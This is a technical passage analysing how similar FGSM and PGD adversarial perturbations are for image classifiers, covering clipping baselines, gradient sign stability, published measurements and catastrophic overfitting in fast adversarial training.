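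Signs can differ at many pixels with little effect on the attack. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, argue that gradient entries close to zero easily change sign as the image moves within the ball. In some of their training runs on colour photographs, they zeroed the smallest 35% of entries. If that share of signs were random, two perturbations would differ at 17.5% of pixels and have a similarity of 0.65, although they might raise the loss by nearly the same amount. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested a version of FGSM that kept only 30% of the signs and randomised the rest. Its expected similarity to full FGSM is 0.3 before clipping, yet it fooled a standard MNIST network on most digits.

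If an FGSM and a PGD perturbation change the same pixels, that is weak evidence that they are similar, since both attacks can change nearly every pixel. Even sparse perturbations that change the same pixels can have different effects. In an MNIST experiment from *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), the attack could change only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images, but by any amount. Different changes to those 11 pixels made a small network classify one image of a 7 as each of the other nine digits.

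Matching labels don't imply matching perturbations either. In *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, Jung, Akhtar and Hassan ran 16 gradient attacks on four ImageNet networks, using 1,000 photographs. The closest pair, two versions of the basic iterative method with different norms, produced the same label for 973 photographs on one network. On another network, max-norm PGD and the one-step max-norm attack produced the same label for only 363. However, the one-step attack fooled that network on 663 photographs, so the two attacks gave the same wrong label for about 55% of the photographs on which both succeeded.

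Much of this agreement may come from the network and the photograph. In 52% of all the attacks, the wrong label was the one the network had ranked second for the unaltered photograph. Quite different perturbations can push an image towards the same second-ranked label. On MNIST, two attacks that each picked one of the nine wrong digits at random would agree 11% of the time, but a fair baseline is higher for any digit that closely resembles another, such as a 4 that looks like a 9.

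### What display scaling hides

A perturbation contains negative numbers, so a program must rescale it to show it as a picture. Programs commonly map the most negative change to black, zero to mid-grey and the most positive change to white. Any pattern of ±ε then appears as black and white pixels. Two perturbations with the same signs, one with ε = 0.01 and the other with ε = 0.3, therefore give identical pictures, although only the second is easy to see on a digit.

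Unless the signs form large patches, the dots look like the same speckle for every attack. A pair of patterns that agree at 50% of their pixels is hard to distinguish by eye from a pair that agree at 75%, even though their similarity scores are 0 and 0.5.

Other display choices can create or hide a resemblance. Jung and colleagues show one perturbation at 16 times its real size. Menn and colleagues multiply untargeted perturbations by −1 and then adjust their mean and spread to match typical photographs. This helps them find hidden outlines, but multiplying only one of two exactly opposite perturbations by −1 would make them look identical.

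Without enlargement, all small perturbations look alike because none is visible. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve found in *Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain* that each method they tried could fool a photograph classifier with changes invisible to the naked eye. But each method's perturbations had a different characteristic pattern.

### How similar are two random perturbations?

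Suppose an independent coin toss sets each pixel of two perturbations to +ε or −ε. Their cosine similarity is then the average of 784 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its expected value is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√784 = 1/28, or about 0.036. Around 95% of such pairs have a cosine similarity between −0.07 and 0.07, which means their signs agree at 46% to 54% of pixels.

Against this baseline, even a score of 0.2 is far higher than chance would normally produce. The spread shrinks as images get larger. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives a standard deviation of 1/388. An angle of 80° between two perturbations can therefore be a clear sign of shared structure.

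The signs of real gradients are less random than coin tosses, because neighbouring pixels often share a sign. If signs came in blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, an MNIST perturbation would contain only 196 independent signs, and the standard deviation would double to 1/14.

Mądry and colleagues computed the angles between the gradients of two separately trained MNIST networks on the same digit. As a baseline, they computed the angles between gradients for random pairs of digits on one network. The gradients for the same digit were somewhat correlated, while those for random pairs appeared uncorrelated. Clipping doesn't affect this comparison because it changes the perturbed image, not the gradient at the original image.

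### The clipped baseline on MNIST

Pixel-range clipping raises the baseline for perturbations, because it cancels any change that would darken a black pixel or brighten a white one.

Consider a digit with only black and white pixels. After clipping, each random pattern changes about half of the n pixels, which gives it a squared length of nε²/2. Both patterns change the same pixel about a quarter of the time, and always in the same direction, so the top of the cosine fraction is nε²/4. The expected similarity is approximately

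(nε²/4) / (nε²/2) = 0.5.

Two unrelated perturbations are therefore about 60° apart instead of 90°. Their cosine similarity doesn't depend on ε, and its standard deviation for 784 pixels is only about 0.02.

The same argument applies to related perturbations. Suppose their signs disagree at a share p of the pixels before clipping, and each sign is equally likely to point in the allowed direction. The probability that both perturbations change a given pixel is then (1 − p)/2, and their similarity is 1 − p after clipping, compared with 1 − 2p before.

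| Signs that disagree before clipping | Similarity before clipping | Similarity after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 |

A clipped score of 0.8 therefore reflects the same agreement as an unclipped score of 0.6. On a purely black-and-white digit, two clipped perturbations can't score below 0, because they never push the same pixel in opposite directions.

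Real digits contain some grey pixels. With the pixel shares that *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* reports, the expected similarity of two clipped coin-toss patterns is about 0.42 at ε = 0.3. Grey pixels lower this baseline because they can get lighter or darker, so they lengthen the perturbations without adding much agreement between them.

The baseline can also be higher than 0.5. If two otherwise unrelated attacks each push 70% of the pixels of a black-and-white digit in the allowed direction, their expected similarity is 0.7. Two attacks that both tend to brighten the background can therefore score well even if the particular background pixels they brighten are unrelated. A fair baseline would keep each attack's share of changed pixels and shuffle their positions separately within the background and the strokes.

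A random start has a similar effect on PGD. Two random starting points around a black-and-white digit have a similarity of about 0.38 after clipping, before the attack computes any gradients.

When clipping leaves some pixels unchanged, sign agreement depends on how those pixels are counted. For two random patterns on a black-and-white digit, both change 25% of the pixels, neither changes another 25%, and only one changes the remaining 50%. Their agreement is 25% if only pixels changed by both count as matches, 50% if pixels changed by neither also count, and 100% if the comparison drops every pixel that either pattern leaves unchanged. Comparing the signs before clipping avoids the problem. Using only grey pixels that can change in either direction also avoids it, although with 80 such pixels the standard deviation of the cosine rises to 0.11.

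Clipping matters much less on colour images, where few values lie at the ends of the range. According to *SparseFool* (2018), clipping has only a minor effect on perturbations that spread small changes over many pixels. It has a large effect on sparse perturbations, and reduced the success rate of one sparse attack from almost 100% to 13%.

Rescaling can't remove this effect of clipping. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) describes how to enlarge a noise perturbation so that it has the intended size after clipping, but black pixels can still only get brighter and white pixels can only get darker.

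### Checking the derivation against published measurements

Menn and colleagues left their adversarial images unclipped because clipping makes a perturbation resemble the original image. In their example, a photograph of a lemon, the clipped perturbation follows the lemon's outline more closely than the unclipped one. The effect should be stronger on MNIST. If a program displays a clipped coin-toss pattern with zero as mid-grey, the background becomes a mixture of grey and white dots and the strokes a mixture of grey and black, so the digit is visible even though the pattern was pure noise before clipping.

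The derivation fits less well with the nearly perpendicular perturbations that PGD reached from different random starts. It predicts angles of 60° to 65° between unrelated clipped patterns on MNIST, not 90°. Mądry and colleagues don't mention clipping when they describe this measurement, so they may have compared unclipped perturbations. They also summarise MNIST and CIFAR-10 together, and unrelated perturbations of CIFAR-10's colour photographs should be nearly perpendicular.

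The measured distances complicate this explanation, because the perturbations were about as far apart as two random points in the max-norm ball. Unclipped patterns with every pixel at ±ε and an angle of 90° would be about 1.7 times that far apart, while independent clipped patterns on a black-and-white digit would be about 0.87 times as far apart. The angles fit unclipped perturbations better and the distances fit clipped ones better, unless many pixels stopped short of the bound. The 0.5 baseline follows from the arithmetic of clipping, but these measurements don't confirm it for PGD.

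## Why FGSM and PGD can reach nearly the same perturbation

Two unrelated perturbations of an MNIST digit have an expected cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 after clipping. FGSM and PGD can score much higher, and under the right conditions they produce exactly the same perturbation. The argument has four premises:

1. Both attacks raise the same loss on the same network, so they compute the same input gradient at any given image.
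2. Both take steps in the direction of the gradient's signs, and both keep every pixel within ε of its original value.
3. The signs barely change inside the max-norm ball.
4. PGD's steps add up to enough movement for every pixel to reach the bound.

PGD then moves each pixel in the same direction at every step until the projection stops it at +ε or −ε. FGSM moves the pixel to the same value in one step, so both attacks end at the same corner of the ball.

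The first two premises hold by design if both attacks are untargeted and use cross-entropy. The fourth depends on PGD's settings. The third is a claim about the network, and researchers disagree about how closely it holds.

### Proof for signs that never change

Suppose the gradient at each pixel i has the same non-zero sign sᵢ at every image in the ball, although its size may vary. FGSM's corner is c = x + εs. Let z be any other image in the ball, and move in a straight line from z to c. Pixel i changes by cᵢ − zᵢ, which is either 0 or has the sign sᵢ, because cᵢ is the end of the pixel's allowed range in that direction. The loss therefore changes along the line at the rate

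Σ gᵢ(cᵢ − zᵢ) = Σ |gᵢ| · |cᵢ − zᵢ|.

Since z and c differ in at least one pixel, this rate is positive all the way from z to c, so the loss is higher at c than at z. Because z could be any other image in the ball, c is the unique maximum.

PGD reaches c because each step moves pixel i by α towards cᵢ, and the projection stops the pixel there. This takes ε/α steps from the original image, rounded up. The worst random start is twice as far from c, so it takes 2ε/α steps, also rounded up.

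The proof still holds when pixels are clipped to their valid range, because each pixel's allowed values still form an interval. The maximum is now the clipped FGSM image. A black pixel with a negative gradient ends at 0 in both attacks, and PGD removes any brightness that a random start added to it.

FGSM and PGD can match even when the loss isn't linear. Logistic regression has a curved loss, but for a given label the signs of its gradient are the same at every input, so both attacks produce the same perturbation.

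### Agreeing on the wrong corner

If PGD starts at the original image, it can match FGSM under a weaker condition. Its first step moves along the straight line towards FGSM's corner. Without pixel-range clipping, later steps stay on that line as long as the gradient's signs don't change along it, so the gradient elsewhere in the ball has no effect.

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020) use a sketch of a two-step attack in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* to argue that the two directions become identical as the curvature along the FGSM direction approaches zero. They measure this curvature by the Euclidean length of the difference between the gradients at the original image and at the FGSM image. This measure is only a rough guide to agreement, because a gradient that doubles in size gives a high curvature value even if no signs change, and a small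 difference can flip the signs of many pixels whose gradients are close to zero.

Agreement on this line doesn't mean that either attack has found the worst perturbation. Take three pixels with

ΔL = 0.1δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₁δ₂ − δ₁δ₃ − δ₂δ₃

and ε = 0.3. From the original image, PGD raises all three pixels together. The gradients at pixels 1 and 2 stay at 0.1 along the way, and the gradient at pixel 3 never falls below 0.4. PGD therefore ends at (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), exactly like FGSM, with a gain of 0.27. But (−0.3, −0.3, 0.3) gains 0.51. Some random starts lead PGD to this better corner, where its cosine similarity with FGSM is −0.33.

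### Which pixels keep their sign

Let Hᵢⱼ be the rate at which the gradient at pixel i changes as pixel j gets brighter. These second derivatives form a table of 784 by 784 numbers, the Hessian, and row i contains the influence of every pixel on gᵢ. No pixel can move by more than ε, so gᵢ can change by at most

ε (|Hᵢ₁| + |Hᵢ₂| + … + |Hᵢ,₇₈₄|),

where each term takes its largest value in the ball. If |gᵢ| at the original image is greater than this, pixel i keeps its sign throughout the ball.

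In the four-pixel example with an interaction, the only non-zero second derivatives are those linking pixels 1 and 3, which equal −0.4. At ε = 0.3, the gradient at each of these pixels can change by up to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Pixel 1 has a gradient of 0.8, so its sign cannot flip. Pixel 3 has a gradient of only 0.05, so its sign can flip, and under PGD it did. Pixels 2 and 4 have no interactions, so their gradients keep their signs at any ε. Below ε = 0.125, the condition holds at all four pixels and the two attacks agree exactly. Above it, they disagree at pixel 3 and their similarity falls to 0.5.

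A pixel can fail the condition even if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout the attack. If the interaction were +0.4δ₁δ₃, pixel 3 would fail by the same margin, but raising pixel 1 would increase pixel 3's gradient from 0.05 to 0.17, so FGSM and PGD would agree. With 784 pixels, the condition is probably very cautious, because it is based on the worst case, where all the influences on a pixel push its gradient in the same direction. If the influences had equal sizes and random signs, their combined effect would typically be 28 times smaller than that.

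The condition also needs adjusting for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(0, z). The second derivatives of their scores are zero except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps. The total size of these jumps and the smooth curvature of the cross-entropy loss limit how far gᵢ can change.

### How quickly agreement falls

For a given amount of curvature, the gradient's sign flips first at the pixels where the gradient is smallest in magnitude. A larger ε or more curvature makes more pixels fail the condition, so the attacks should generally agree less.

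A simple model gives rough numbers. Suppose the original gradient's entries are normally distributed, and moving to the end of the attack adds an independent, normally distributed change to each. Suppose also that PGD's final perturbation has the same signs as this new gradient and is at the bound in every pixel.

| Typical change, relative to a typical entry | Similarity of the two gradients | Signs that flip | Similarity of the perturbations, unclipped |
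|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 15% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 35% | 0.30 |

If the second derivatives are constant, doubling either ε or the curvature doubles the typical change in the gradient. The perturbations separate much sooner than the gradients do, because even a small change can flip the gradient's sign at a pixel where it is close to zero. Most flips occur at such pixels, so they affect the loss less than the same number of flips spread evenly across the image would.

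*SORA* proves a related rule for a single small step of size α in a direction v. The cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the step falls below 1 by approximately

(α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖²,

where h is the Hessian times v, divided by the length of the gradient, and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient. The parallel part only makes the gradient longer or shorter, so it doesn't turn it. Halving the step reduces this shortfall to a quarter. The angle between the gradients only halves, however, and in the normal model the share of flipped signs is proportional to that angle. A smaller ε therefore brings the perturbations together more slowly than the gradients.

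The formula also divides the curvature by the gradient's length. The gradient's direction can therefore be unstable even where the loss surface is nearly flat, because a small absolute change can turn a small gradient.

### Differences that come from the settings alone

PGD can miss FGSM's corner even on a perfectly linear loss. Suppose PGD uses Mądry and colleagues' MNIST settings, with 40 steps of 0.01, ε = 0.3 and a uniform random start, and there is no pixel-range clipping. If the gradient is positive, the third of pixels whose perturbations start below −0.1 don't reach the bound, and their final perturbations are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3.

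The average change is then ⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.267, and the average squared change is ⅔ × 0.09 + ⅓ × 0.0433 = 0.0744. FGSM changes every pixel by exactly 0.3, so the expected cosine similarity is approximately

0.267 / √0.0744 = 0.98.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of steps.

| Steps of 0.01 | Pixels short of the bound | Sign agreement | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
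| 10 | 83% | 67% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 67% | 83% | 0.78 |
| 30 | 50% | 100% | 0.92 |
| 40 | 33% | 100% | 0.98 |
| 50 | 17% | 100% | 0.997 |
| 60 | 0% | 100% | 1 |

An attack that stops too early can therefore produce a low score. Durgule used 20 steps of 0.25ε, which add up to 5ε, more than enough to cross the ball from any starting point.

On real digits, clipping nearly removes the gap at 40 steps, because only the 80 or so grey pixels can stop short of their limits. Even if all of them were mid-grey, the expected similarity would be above 0.99.

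Pixels with a gradient of exactly 0 can make a much larger difference. If sign(0) = 0, FGSM leaves them unchanged, while PGD leaves them at their random starting values. This might happen at all 640 background pixels of a digit on the adversarially trained network whose first layer ignores faint ink. In that case, even if the attacks agree at the other 144 pixels, their similarity is only about 0.7, because half of PGD's squared length is noise from the random start, which has no effect on the loss. Starting PGD at the original image, or resetting those pixels before the comparison, would remove the difference.

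### Are neural networks linear enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks behave almost linearly. As support, they pointed out that ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and that designers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the nearly linear part of the curve. To illustrate this, they plotted a maxout network's ten scores as they moved a test image of a 4 along its FGSM direction. The scores followed straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε.

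They also tested softmax regression, a linear model, on the maxout network's adversarial examples. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This suggests that many of the maxout network's errors have a linear component. However, neither this result nor the plot for one digit measures how stable the gradient's signs are.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested linearity more directly. Its algorithm follows a straight line through the input space and finds every point where a hidden unit switches on or off. Between consecutive points, the network's scores are exactly linear, so their gradients are constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the algorithm to the line from each test image to its FGSM version, and to a line of the same length in a random direction.

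The FGSM lines crossed many linear pieces, whereas a strictly linear network would have only one on each line. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median FGSM line had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as its random counterpart. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so around a quarter of the images showed no excess. The median ratio was 1.22 for networks trained on PGD examples and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, a method that optimises a provable bound on the loss.

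The number of pieces is a poor measure of how much the gradient changes. For example, a random network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units might start with half of them on. If five of those units switch off and five others switch on, the line has eleven pieces, but the gradient still shares 495 of its 500 terms with the original. The two gradients therefore have a similarity of about 0.99, and their sign patterns have a similarity of about 0.91.

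The linear explanation requires only a roughly constant gradient, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the other pieces, weighting each piece by its length. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the linear approximation was poor.

This result is strong evidence against treating the gradient's size as constant, but it doesn't show whether the signs change. If the gradient grew to 3.5 times its original size without changing direction, the error would be 250%, but FGSM and PGD would still agree perfectly. If the error instead came from an unrelated change 2.5 times as large as the original gradient, about 38% of the signs would flip and the similarity would fall to 0.24. Counting sign changes along the same lines would distinguish these cases.

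Later evidence also points to extra curvature in adversarial directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied decision boundaries, the surfaces where a network's predicted class changes. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible. The boundary curved more within the space spanned by these directions than within random spaces of the same kind, and adversarial training made it flatter. These results support the general pattern, but they do not give a rate of sign changes because the study measured the boundary rather than the loss throughout the ball.

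Durgule measured how far the gradient turns in Fashion-MNIST networks under PGD at ε = 0.1. The gradients before and after the first step, which was a quarter of ε, had an average similarity of 0.76 for a network trained on PGD examples at ε = 0.1, but only 0.20 for one trained at ε = 0.2. Under the normal model, about 23% and 44% of signs would flip after that step. This conversion is rough because the similarities varied widely between images, but the third premise clearly fails for many of them. Durgule suggests that training at the larger bound had flattened the loss surface, which would fit the division by gradient length in *SORA*'s formula.

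PGD's greater success is further evidence that the gradient's signs do not stay constant. If the loss were linear, no attack within the same bound could do better than FGSM. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the gap between the two attacks' success rates to argue that local non-linearity is a critical factor. The gap ranges from 6 percentage points on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, even when PGD has 20 restarts, to more than 70 points on the VGG-16 network that Mandal attacked.

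The success rates don't measure how many signs differ between the two perturbations. PGD could fool a network by flipping the signs at a few important pixels, which would leave its perturbation very similar to FGSM's. It could also flip the signs at hundreds of pixels that have little effect on the output, without changing the predicted label.

FGSM and PGD reach the same perturbation on a two-class linear classifier, whether or not it fools the classifier. Evidence against linearity as a complete explanation of why adversarial examples exist therefore doesn't affect the argument about matching perturbations. For example, *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) recounts that Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier without adversarial examples and showed that vulnerability to them need not increase with more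 input dimensions.

### How a changing gradient can still be useful

FGSM can succeed even if the gradient changes along the step. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a perturbation need only have a positive dot product with the gradient and be large enough. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, bounded the error of the linear approximation. If it predicts that a step along the gradient will change the network's output by η, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the length of that step. If the gradient never changes by more than a third of its original length, the step achieves at least two thirds of the predicted effect.

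They applied this to networks with one hidden layer and random weights, which classify an input by the sign of a single output. For an input with d numbers and Euclidean length √d, the size of the output and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1. A step of length about 1 is therefore enough to change the classification, although it is only 1/√d as long as the input.

Very close to the input, the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches. Over distances long enough for many units to switch but much shorter than √d, each jump is small compared with the whole gradient, and the network behaves almost linearly. The gradient at the input can therefore remain a good approximation along a line that crosses many linear pieces. At distances comparable to √d, the network's behaviour can be complicated.

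For MNIST, √d is 28 and a typical digit has a length of about 9. The successful step would then be about 0.3 long, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.01. At ε = 0.3, an FGSM perturbation is up to 8.4 long before clipping and around 6 after it, which is comparable to the digit's length. The theory establishes near-linearity only for perturbations much smaller than those usually used on MNIST. It also describes random networks, and training can change the gradients considerably.

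Later proofs cover more kinds of random network. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that the gradient barely changes in a large ball around the input, but its proof requires layers far wider than those in any practical network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient-based search finds adversarial examples for fully connected networks with many types of hidden unit.

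*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) relates the density of kinks in trained networks to robustness through total variation, which measures how much the output changes across the data. If this variation is small enough compared with the network's margin at a point, no adversarial examples exist within a given distance of that point. The result helps explain why robust networks may have fewer kinks, but it doesn't show that their gradient signs stay constant.

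Recent theory still uses the first-order view. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the FGSM direction from it and calls the calculation the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the one-step result to random convolutional networks with two classes. Their proof sketch has three parts. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a in size, the gradient's length is at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Its length therefore stays above 2C/3. An attack that follows the gradient for the full distance changes the output by at least

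(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is enough to reverse its sign. The full proof shows that a single step also works, with probability at least 95%. It requires smooth hidden units, which excludes ReLU, as well as a fixed number of layers whose widths don't increase too much from one to the next.

These conditions guarantee that a step along the gradient succeeds, but not that FGSM and PGD produce the same perturbation. If the gradient changes by a third of its length, its direction can turn by up to 19.5°. If its entries are normally distributed, a turn that large flips about 11% of the signs and lowers the similarity of the two sign patterns to 0.78. One gradient can therefore be accurate enough to fool the network even if PGD changes dozens of pixels in the opposite direction from FGSM.

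## How similar FGSM and PGD perturbations are when measured

Published cosine similarities between FGSM and PGD perturbations range from 0.03 to 0.79, depending mainly on how the network was trained and on ε. All of them were measured on CIFAR-10. A search found no direct measurement on MNIST, so the evidence there is indirect and comes from comparing PGD runs with each other and with the original gradient.

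### MNIST and repeated PGD runs

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts and found that the resulting perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. Some had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, and the overall correlation with that gradient weakened as ε grew. The paper summarises MNIST and CIFAR-10 together and gives no averages or values of ε for these comparisons.

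An FGSM perturbation always has a positive dot product with the loss gradient at the original image. If a PGD perturbation has a negative dot product with that gradient, the linear approximation at the original image predicts that the loss will fall. PGD still reached a high loss, so the gradient must have changed a lot along the way.

The angles between PGD runs also limit how closely FGSM can match them. FGSM gives one perturbation per image, and one vector can't point in nearly the same direction as many vectors that are perpendicular to each other. If many PGD perturbations have an average cosine similarity of c with one another, their average similarity to any one vector is at most about √c. An average of 0.05, or roughly 87°, gives a limit of 0.22. Clipped MNIST perturbations have a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 even when they are unrelated, which raises the limit to between 0.63 and 0.71.

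The same paper remarks that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to PGD's, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against. The paper gives no figures for this, but the remark fits the condition for stable gradient signs, which more pixels meet as ε shrinks.

Different PGD runs can even end at exactly the same perturbation. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, wanted 50 different perturbations of each image for experiments that included ImageNet networks. PGD with 64 steps frequently returned the same perturbation several times, particularly on adversarially trained networks, so they switched to FGSM with a random start. They didn't count the repeats, but repeats should occur when gradient signs barely change, since every run then ends at the same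 corner of the ball.

Repeated perturbations and nearly perpendicular ones are opposite results. The size of ε may explain part of the difference. Dapello and colleagues used at most 8/255 for their ImageNet networks, about a tenth of the usual 0.3 on MNIST. But ε can't explain all of it, because Mądry and colleagues also used 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Direct measurements on CIFAR-10

In 2022, Gomes measured the average similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations. PGD took 10 steps of ε/4, enough to reach the bound from any starting point. The table shows the results on test images, along with each network's accuracy under the two attacks at ε = 8/255. PGD took 25 steps of ε/10 for the accuracy measurements.

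One of the networks showed catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses during FGSM training while accuracy under FGSM rises. CURE is a training method that penalises curvature, and Adversarial Interpolation is a published defence.

| Training | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Similarity at 8/255 | Similarity at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
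| Standard, ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Standard, WideResNet-28, 100 epochs | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| FGSM at 8/255, intact | 33.5% | 27.5% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| FGSM at 8/255, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| CURE | 40.5% | 35.5% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
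| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images. This is a small sample, but the differences in similarity are large.

If every pixel value changes by ±ε, a similarity of 0.72 means that 14% of the signs differ, and 0.06 means that 47% do, close to the 50% expected by chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the similarity of two random sign patterns has a standard deviation of about 0.018. An average of 0.06 over many images is still above chance. These figures describe attacks on one network at a time. Menn and colleagues found that averaging perturbations over many networks raises the similarity between attacks.

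Similarity also varies among standard networks. For ResNet-18, it was 0.29 after 20 epochs and 0.06 after 100, so longer training may reduce it, though this is a single comparison. FGSM lowered the 20-epoch network's accuracy to 3.0%, nearly as low as PGD did, even though about 35% of the signs differed.

Similarity fell for every network when ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. The normal model of changing gradient signs predicts the size of this fall quite well. Starting from the 8/255 results, it predicts a similarity of 0.52 for the network trained on PGD at 8/255 (measured 0.58), 0.15 for the 20-epoch ResNet-18 (measured 0.18) and 0.04 for the WideResNet-28 (measured 0.04).

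Gomes also measured how much PGD changes direction between consecutive iterations. The average similarity was 0.04 on the standard 100-epoch ResNet-18 and 0.59 on the network trained with PGD at 8/255. These figures evidently describe individual steps, because the accumulated perturbation can't turn by almost 90° in one step of ε/4. On average, each step on the standard network was therefore nearly unrelated in direction to the one before it.

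The paper doesn't specify whether PGD began at a random point, which can affect the similarity on such a network. If PGD began at the original image, its first step would match FGSM's, and the similarity would still be about 0.25 even if the next nine steps were unrelated. The measured similarity of 0.06 therefore suggests that PGD began at a random point or that its later steps cancelled the first.

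If the starts were random, the PGD-trained network's similarity of 0.72 conflicts with Mądry and colleagues' finding that runs are nearly perpendicular to one another. By the √c limit, runs with an average similarity of 0.72 to FGSM must have an average similarity of at least 0.52 to one another, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 59°. The 90° result may describe mainly standard networks, but we can't tell from the pooled summary.

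### Why FGSM training can collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter identified catastrophic overfitting in 2020. It often happens within a single epoch, and accuracy on unaltered images stays high. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still calls it a central obstacle to fast adversarial training.

FGSM training lowers the loss at only one perturbed image per original. The network can achieve this by becoming robust throughout the ball, or by bending the loss so that the FGSM step leads to a harmless place. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction rises by

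s · t(1 − t),

where t is the fraction of the full step and s is a positive number. At the original image the loss is rising at rate s, so FGSM takes the full step to t = 1, where the total increase is zero. Halfway there, the loss is higher by s/4. FGSM training never uses that point, so nothing pushes its loss down. PGD with steps of a quarter reaches it after two steps and can then search in other directions.

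Real networks show the same pattern. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In networks with misleading gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then quickly fell. *SORA*, from 2026, tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes, and accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. In the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network withstands only certain step sizes.

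As with label leaking, FGSM images can become easier to classify than unaltered ones. Gomes's network trained at 16/255 correctly classified 88.5% of FGSM images at that bound, compared with 71.0% of unaltered images. Some FGSM images have a lower loss than their originals, even though the attack is meant to increase the loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 explanation was that the gradient varies so much around an image that the FGSM direction becomes noisy. They also proved that, for suitable random weights, the angle between nearby gradients is bounded before training, which partly explains why collapse takes some epochs to appear.

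Golgooni and colleagues proposed in 2021 that tiny gradient entries trigger the collapse. A small change in the weights can flip the signs of many of these entries at once, which abruptly changes the training images and can cause a large weight update. On CIFAR-10, the weights changed sharply in the same epoch as the collapse. Zeroing the smallest 35% of gradient entries prevented the collapse, and the resulting network had 47.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 50.0% for a network trained on 10-step PGD.

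The norm may also matter. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, saw collapse on CIFAR-10 under a max-norm bound of 8/255 but not under a Euclidean bound of 32/255. They link it to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, measured by

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)².

PR₁ is a rough count of the pixels that matter to the loss. Dividing it by the number of pixels and taking the square root gives the cosine between the gradient and its signs. In the four-pixel FGSM example, that cosine was 0.75, so PR₁ is about 2.25 out of 4. When PR₁ is low, many of the pixels that FGSM changes by the full amount have little effect on the loss.

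Their comparison of the two norms is confounded by perturbation size. A max-norm perturbation of 8/255 at every value has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 14 times the Euclidean bound they used. The Euclidean network may have stayed stable simply because its perturbations were much shorter.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation for collapse. It argues that the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that switches a network to a chosen answer. This is compatible with the bent loss, which describes the shape of the failure rather than what the network has learned to recognise.

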